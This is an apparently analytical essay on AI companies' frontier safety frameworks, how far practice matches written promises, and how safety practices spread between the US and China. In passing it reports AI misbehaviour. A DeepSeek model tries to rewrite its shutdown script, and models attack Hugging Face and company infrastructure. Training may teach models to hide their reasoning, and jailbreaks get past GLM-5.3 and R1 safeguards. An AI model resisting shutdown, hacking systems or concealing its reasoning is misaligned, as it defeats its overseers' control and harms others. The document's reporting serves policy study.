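In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0 percent, an exemplary one gets 100, and "we may" scores lower than "we will." Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18.

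Low totals are not surprising, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The "peer ceiling" is more informative. It is the score of an imaginary company that took the best passage on each criterion from whichever company wrote it. Here is how it works with three invented companies and three criteria of equal weight:

| | Danger thresholds | Outside audits | Emergency drills | Overall |
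|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Company B | 0 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Company C | 10 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Peer ceiling | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

If no company scored above 25 percent, one that copied company A's thresholds, company B's audits and company C's drills might still score 50. The actual peer ceiling, the score a company would get by combining its peers' best practices, is 54 percent, three times the median. The 36 points between the median and the ceiling represent practices that are in some company's framework but have not spread to the typical one. The remaining 46 points are for practices that no company has yet written down.

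The balance differs by subject:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Points a typical company could gain by copying | Points no company has earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21 | 33 | 46 |
| Identifying risks | 16 | 31 | 53 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17 | 22 | 61 |

Companies have the most to copy from each other in governance. G42 scored 90 percent for a formal committee of managers that oversees AI risk, and nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. Anyone can read G42's description, and banks have long had such committees, so a company could set one up without tacit knowledge or a friend at G42. Reluctance therefore explains this gap better than a lack of close ties between researchers. Companies may be reluctant because a committee with real authority could delay a release. In risk analysis, by contrast, companies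 have few good methods to copy.

The ceiling probably overstates how much there is to copy. Scoring takes judgment, so the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to be one where the scorers were generous. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which earned several of the top scores. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders. They point out that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. If so, part of the ceiling reflects promises that are decoupled from practice.

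Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks and could not observe what the companies did. They acknowledge that a company could score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. Their ranking also differs from broader ones. They scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind (21 percent to 20), while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

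The clearest mismatch between document and conduct involves xAI, which had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. On hacking tests, Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. A company may also do more than its documents say, taking precautions that it prefers not to promise in public.

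### Behind Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders need internal records to compare a company's conduct with its documents. Anthropic's regular risk reports, with METR's reviews of them, come closest to providing such a comparison. Part of the August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues there, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment.

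In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion more than with its argument. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

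This result complicates any count of adopters. Anthropic has a written procedure, follows it, and reached a conclusion that outsiders share. But if the models were safe mostly because they were weak, the procedure added little protection, and following it might lead to the same reassuring conclusion about a stronger model that isn't safe.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, under an arrangement that came before METR's employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They were comparing one document with a fuller one, which is only slightly closer to observing conduct.

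Anthropic's admissions are more direct evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that the company disclosed in August. Its training had often exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. A production training run had included direct training on misaligned behavior. In another case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring.

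Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low," after security incidents involving the models, SiliconANGLE reports. A procedure kept only for show would probably not produce such admissions, but they show that some of Anthropic's precautions had not become routine. A company that looked less carefully or published less would seem to have a better record.

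### When a written promise starts to bind

Defenders of formal adoption reply that even a company's empty promise can come to change what it does. Once the promise is in writing, employees can quote it to their managers, auditors can check the company's records against it, and courts can punish the company for breaking it.

Time alone doesn't seem to turn adoption on paper into practice, since American trial reporting had stopped improving. In the cases from science, how closely practice follows policy varies much more with who checks and what they can withhold.

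| Promise | Who could check | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Supply data on request | Whoever asks | 7% |
| Post trial results, British universities | Anyone, but with no penalty in most cases | About 10% |
| Follow a preregistered plan or disclose every change | Readers who open the plan | 11% |
| Post trial results on time, under American law | A regulator that had fined nobody | 41% |
| Post reusable data, at *Cognition* | A journal that could refuse the paper | 49% |
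| Post the results of trials behind approved drugs | A regulator that could refuse the drug | 100% |

Some of these promises are harder to keep than others, and the studies measured them differently, so the order is only suggestive. But people kept their promises most often when they needed something from a body that could check whether they had kept them before granting it. No AI company currently needs a regulator to approve its safety tests before every release.

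Anthropic's staff provide some support for the reply. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed misalignment risk "as practice for potential future" obligations under the company's policy. They included reviews by other Anthropic staff and by METR. Within a year, this voluntary exercise had become a regular report. Employees elsewhere may find it harder to hold managers to their word. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90 percent for commitments that let staff report violations, while most of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

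Auditors have changed documents. METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3 (METR, 2026). METR also expected a revision in May, after finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. There is less evidence that auditors change daily work, and the best example is still OpenAI's wider monitoring of its training runs.

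Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is getting ahead of the science. Companies make few standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A trial's results, by contrast, are either in the registry or not. An auditor could therefore confirm that an AI company ran a promised test long before anyone could judge whether it was good enough.

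Courts can broaden existing requirements. In February 2020, an American federal court ruled that the duty to report results also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, so the count of four overdue British trials probably misses many violations. But violators face no penalty until someone enforces the law. California can fine an AI company for breaking the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

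Companies can also protect themselves by choosing softer words. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function." California's law took effect only in January 2026, so fear of fines can't be the whole explanation. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, similarly objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written for legal purposes, contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. This behavior fits the calculation about policies, which predicts that companies will promise less if the consequences of breaking a promise grow while the consequences of not making one stay small.

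Researchers could find out how far companies' practice departs from their AI frameworks by copying the method that Claesen and colleagues used on preregistrations. They would list every promise in the twelve frameworks with a date or a definite action, compare each with what the company did for its next few major releases, and show the company the results before publishing. They could use public documents to check whether test results appeared on time. An embedded evaluator could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised on models it never released.

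## Whether practices cross national borders, above all between the United States and China

If rivalry and law stop safety practices from spreading anywhere, they should do so between the United States and China. None of the twelve companies with a safety framework in December 2025 was Chinese, but on December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy with conditions for releasing its most capable models. DeepSeek might have copied foreign companies, responded to regulators, or worried about what its own models could do. Joint research is a less likely explanation, because few American and Chinese researchers write AI papers together.

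### Joint papers between the two countries

At NeurIPS in 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0 percent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, according to a count by the magazine WIRED. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 did (2.7 percent). Such collaborations are rare but have continued through years of political tension. Researchers in each country also build on models from the other without writing papers together. In 2025, 106 papers with Chinese authors featured Meta's Llama models, and 63 with American authors featured Alibaba's Qwen.

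Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that the number of joint American and Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. In 2021 it grew by only 2.1 percent, the slowest rate of the period.

People who move between the countries may matter more than the number of papers suggests. *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli et al., 2024) studied more than 350,000 AI scientists. For each country, most of the scientists who moved there came from the other, and they often kept writing papers with people in the country they had left.

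Very little of this research concerns safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research between 2017 and 2022, and found that Chinese organizations were less prominent in it than in AI research generally. At that rate, about three of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS would concern safety. The true number is probably higher, because safety research has grown, but many Chinese engineers are unlikely to learn how to run a difficult test from so few papers.

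Both governments have made contact harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. That March, the American government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which brings together much of the city's AI research, on its Entity List. Organizations under American jurisdiction can no longer trade with the academy or transfer technology to it. They can still talk to it, but it is unclear when a technical conversation counts as a transfer, so cautious people may not talk at all. In March 2026, the NeurIPS organizers announced new restrictions on participants from sanctioned institutions, then quickly reversed them after Chinese researchers threatened a boycott.

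### Frameworks from Seoul to Shanghai

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. None of the three had kept the promise by the second half of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

The wording of the promise crossed the border more easily. The commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely mirror the Seoul text. These commitments came from an industry alliance that belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, so the companies had an official reason to sign as well as a foreign example to copy. In July 2025, companies repeated a slightly expanded version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but DeepSeek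 was not among them.

Whether a company signed was a poor predictor of what it did next. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul and skipped the second Chinese round, yet it published a policy in 2026. Z.ai signed in Seoul but still had no full framework in July 2026.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further than any of the companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, published a framework for managing severe risks. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not go ahead. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models against these lines. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical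 risks.

The Shanghai testers used Inspect, the British institute's free software. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, remarked on how similar their choice of risks and methods had become to that in American and British work. Their work is some of the best evidence that a tool can spread a practice between groups with weak ties, although it can't show how much unwritten know-how the testers had. AI Frontiers nonetheless judged Chinese work on testing far less mature than American and British work.

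Imitation explains the content of the Shanghai framework well, but regulation may decide who has to follow something like it. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety. The deputy chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the public security ministry, a state center that evaluates security, and CAICT. Zhou called for anticipating severe risks at the group's first meeting, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. He can thus adapt a foreign method in his laboratory and then help write it into a Chinese standard, which gives him more influence than a broker such as Carl has.

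In February 2026 CAICT also added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and it has usually published results without naming the companies. Without names, customers and journalists can't hold a company to account for doing badly, which removes most of the pressure behind the race to the top.

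### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

DeepSeek was reportedly testing for severe risks before it had any public policy on them. The report relies on one anonymous source, a person familiar with the matter, who told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that the company had checked its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. Chow reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* that DeepSeek had not publicized the results and that it was unclear which models it had tested, or when.

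If the source was right, DeepSeek had reached, or at least approached, the third depth of adoption without the first two. Counts of published frameworks would not have shown this, or any similar testing at other Chinese companies, because Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not announce such results at the time.

Chow connects the tests with Beijing's efforts to make the industry more aware of severe risks, which suggests official encouragement. But self-replication and hacking were also standard subjects in American and British testing by then, so DeepSeek could have chosen them after reading system cards. It may also have simply been worried about its own models. To weigh these explanations, outsiders would need to know when the testing began and what it found.

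When the British journal *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in 2025, the reviewers asked for more detail, and the company added information about safety. It compared R1 with other models on harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, and judged R1 moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparisons did not include the tests of hacking and self-replication that Chow described. Still, *Nature*'s review led DeepSeek to disclose more than the Seoul commitments had led their Chinese signatories to disclose, because DeepSeek wanted the publication.

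### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. The company said it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). It set up tiered access that let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. A Concordia researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before (ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

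Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only when people use the model through a service that runs them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, and can undo it by training the model further. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

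It is hard to tell what Z.ai checked in those two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on sixteen benchmarks but no results for the new safeguards. Three of the benchmarks measure hacking ability, which is a dangerous capability. Z.ai presented those scores as achievements, although a safety team could read them as warnings. On ExploitBench, which measures progress toward a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0.

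The most direct explanation for the delay is that Z.ai itself found the model risky. It wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected." Z.ai can't have been completely surprised, because it had deliberately let the model practice such tasks in training. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release immediately is also good publicity.

Z.ai also had an example to follow in Anthropic, which in April gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws before others had a similar tool. Z.ai's access for security partners looks much like Anthropic's, including a public count of the flaws its models had found (more than 2,400), but it gave defenders a head start of two weeks rather than months.

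Companies also faced possible new regulation. Chinese officials had been meeting privately with companies, including Z.ai, since June about restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In July, Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, quoted analysts who thought the rules might change soon. A company that shows it can control itself has a better case against strict rules. All three causes probably contributed, and the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

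Z.ai released the weights on August 28, as planned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a clause Z.ai added to the license, which requires any company with revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The clause could make a few of the largest cloud companies adopt safeguards that Z.ai chooses, but a criminal group would not ask for a license. Cornelißen adds that even the most compressed version, at 217 gigabytes, is too large for ordinary computers, and that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

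GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All its gains came from further training, so anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the starting model, though perhaps not the skill or computing power to achieve the same gains. Testing before release covers only the model as released. For open weights, testers would also have to estimate what others could add through further training, as OpenAI did when it trained copies of gpt-oss to be dangerous.

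Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at launch without a delay, one day before the larger model's weights came out (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)). Skipping the delay may have been sensible for a weaker model. Another delay for a future model at least as capable as GLM-5.3 would be a better sign that the practice has become routine.

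Other Chinese developers have since added limits of their own. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model. In tests, M4 had broken cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weakness and attacked the company's own infrastructure, and MiniMax strengthened its defenses in response. MiniMax clearly discovered the risk itself, but it will offer the restricted abilities only to approved research institutions within China, so the decision also serves the Chinese government, which wants to keep valuable technology in the country.

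### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 treats offering a model online and releasing its weights as separate decisions. Before releasing weights, the company must test the model without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers in each area. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the fullest account of the policy.

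| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra analysis of red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Tests show an ample margin below the red lines, and the committee approves |

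The tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a new release elsewhere can move an unchanged model to a different tier. Suppose DeepSeek used ExploitBench to measure hacking ability and had a model that scored 50. Before August 28, 2026, that model would have been in L2, because no open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison except GLM-5.3 scored above 40. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4, the same DeepSeek model would have been in L1 and would not have gone to the committee.

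This is reasonable in that a weaker model adds little danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. But each release makes the next easier to justify, and a careless developer can lower the standard for a careful one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exceptions for when rivals act recklessly have the same weakness. DeepSeek's red lines limit the problem if they are fixed, because the relative tier then determines only how much scrutiny the company applies.

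DeepSeek borrowed part of the policy from a Chinese source. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to the red-line categories in the second version of the Shanghai and Concordia framework. So a practice that began in American companies seems to have reached DeepSeek partly through a Chinese laboratory that had adapted it.

The policy also closely resembles European rules. "Systemic risk" is the EU law's own term for severe risks from the most capable models. The policy's four areas nearly match the four in the EU's code of practice, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also asks for a safety margin. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the law four months before DeepSeek published. Any developer that wants to supply Europe has a reason to prepare, wherever it is based. The resemblance could also have come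 through the Shanghai framework, which covers similar risks.

Chinese rules probably shaped DeepSeek's ethics committee. It has at least seven members, the minimum that China's 2023 ethics review rules set for such committees. Members come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy and technical teams, and outside experts join when needed. American biosafety committees must have permanent outside members, which makes it harder for an institution to keep an awkward decision private.

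DeepSeek's own discoveries are the least documented cause of the policy. About a week before it appeared, Concordia published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. That was probably too late to have prompted a 12-page document. Liu doubts that any AI company will keep its voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real evidence that DeepSeek is keeping its promises will be an L2 or L3 model whose weights it delays or withholds.

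### Weak safeguards, content rules and scarce chips

Independent tests suggest that safeguards on Chinese models have lagged behind the documents. In Concordia's test, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure is more relevant for open-weight models because users can run them without those filters.

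The results for GLM-5.3 were worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, a month after Z.ai had finished strengthening those safeguards. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison calls for caution because Fasano and colleagues published it for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and because Anthropic can surround a closed model with filters that nobody can remove. But a failure rate of at least 64 percent is poor regardless of how Claude performed.

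A 2025 US government test supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute was then called, found that one of DeepSeek's R1 models complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

Chinese rules help explain the gap. China has required tests of public AI services for longer than the United States or the EU, but those tests have mainly covered content. Under a 2024 standard from TC260, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, such as requests for illegal content, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. A company can pass without learning how the model responds to a skilled attacker who rephrases a request twenty times. Once approved, it has no obvious reward for testing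 further. Safety then becomes compliance, as trial registration did for researchers who filled in only the required fields.

China's rules are expanding to cover more AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a roadmap from TC260 that shows growing concern about misuse of open models and loss of control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly mentioned loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The *Forum* expresses doubt that he meant the same thing by it as safety researchers do.

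American export controls on advanced chips may also weaken testing, because thorough tests take a lot of computing power. If a model completes a dangerous task on 5 percent of tries, cutting the tries from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of seeing it succeed at least once from 92 percent to 40 percent. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 went from completing 105 of 869 hacking tasks to completing 130 when the time limit rose from two hours per task to six.

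Observers left the 2026 World AI Conference thinking that Chinese developers had learned to manage the shortage. One burden, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. They can't spend those hours on safety. But the shortage is a poor excuse for publishing no safety results, since Z.ai had enough computing power to run its model at maximum effort on a long list of capability benchmarks, one of them with no time limit.

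Export controls now apply in both directions, since China introduced its own on AI in October 2026. Concordia wrote in its newsletter that it did not expect them to end the release of open weights. If they did, foreign evaluators would lose valuable access to Chinese models. The American center needed no permission to test GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, and published its assessment within three weeks of the release. Chinese evaluators cannot download the weights of the leading American models. Staged release in China could therefore make its models safer but harder for outsiders to check.

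### Institutes, experts and governments

China has had a counterpart to the AI safety institutes since February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association began work on the sidelines of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy that the United States put on its Entity List. AI Frontiers reported that the association had no budget or staff of its own in 2025 and mainly represented China abroad. Its members can test models, but it was not set up to do so itself.

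The association is outside the main network of institutes, which Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded in November 2024. Members of the network have run several joint exercises, in which institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results. One exercise tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part. Institutes learn from these exercises the small decisions that a written method leaves out, so China's absence from them matters more than its absence from a summit would.

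Singapore has partly filled the gap. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American companies, Chinese universities and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities. The list marks areas where even competitors would gain from sharing. Singapore can act as a broker because it belongs to the network and is on good terms with both the United States and China, but it has to be careful not to offend either.

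Experts have also stayed connected through joint reports. Yi Zeng, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel and helps lead the Chinese association, led a report on AI safety with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. About 40 Chinese and international experts contributed, according to a 2025 issue of *AI Safety in China*. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international bodies, including China. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition. These reports spread findings and a shared vocabulary. Readers in China can learn from them that models recognize tests, but not how to design a test that a model won't recognize.

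Official talks between the United States and China began in May 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. At his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement. Most of this is at the first of the four depths of adoption.

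The incident channel could be the most practical result, if people use it. A report from the other country would warn a company about a failure it might share, but classifying incidents the same way would be harder than translating the reports. AI Safety in China describes a Chinese standard that sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. Its examples of cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overwhelming it with requests, so the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the models did the attacking, would not fit the standard well. Officials would need to agree on what counts as an AI escaping control before they could count or compare such cases.

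That incident also led to some unplanned cooperation. Axios reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. The model with weaker safeguards was more useful to the defenders, which is a real drawback of strict ones.

Most countries have little part in this. China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states were not among the network's founders, and Kenya was the only African member. In July 2026, 29 countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI. The White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A country that had to choose might lose access to one side's testing methods while its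 citizens kept using both sides' models.

The United Nations offers a wider forum. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members, two of them Chinese. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach." The panel's job is to assess evidence, so even with full support it would spread practices slowly.

### What rivals can share

Governments sometimes share safety methods with their enemies. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that keep anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States gained from this because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

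In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that helping a rival make its weapons safer depends on how complex the safety technology is. A government can share a simple idea in a speech. More complex technology requires tacit knowledge, so experts have to work closely together, and they may reveal how the weapons work. The same problem arises with AI. If safety methods spread through close collaboration, the hardest ones to learn require the most contact, which also makes them the riskiest to teach a rival.

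Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements are the most suitable areas. Their questions can also be used to roughly rank practices like those at AI companies from safest to most dangerous to share.

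| What one side shares | What the other side gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for staged release | A tested way to decide who gets access first | Very little |
| Software for running tests | Results that both sides can compare | It also helps measure progress in capabilities |
| Reports of incidents | Warning of a failure it may share | Attackers may use a weakness before anyone fixes it |
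| Ways to verify an agreement | Confidence that the other side is complying | Inspections may expose trade or military secrets |
| Training that makes models follow instructions | Models that misbehave less | The models become more useful, including to an army |
| Ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Fewer missed dangers | The same tricks improve performance |
| Detailed questions about biological weapons | A more accurate test | The questions point to the hard steps in making a weapon |

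Many of the practices at the top of the table have already crossed the border. Z.ai uses a form of staged release, and the Shanghai laboratory uses British testing software. Adopting them did not require a treaty or much trust, because the originals were public.

Mutual recognition of test results, which Zhou Bowen wants to explore, would be a bigger step, because each country's regulators would have to trust the other's tests. The two sides could begin with a model whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.3 or gpt-oss. Each would independently run an agreed hacking test, and they would then exchange scores. If one team got 30 percent and the other 55, the first would learn that it was missing something, and neither would have revealed anything about an unreleased model. The second team would still have to decide whether to explain how it got the higher score.

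Laboratories need to share less about biological tests. A laboratory can tell a rival that a model crossed a threshold, how many experts took part and roughly how the model compared with a novice using the internet, without sharing the questions. The rival would then know that the danger exists and that its own models may soon pose it, but it would have to build the test with its own biologists.
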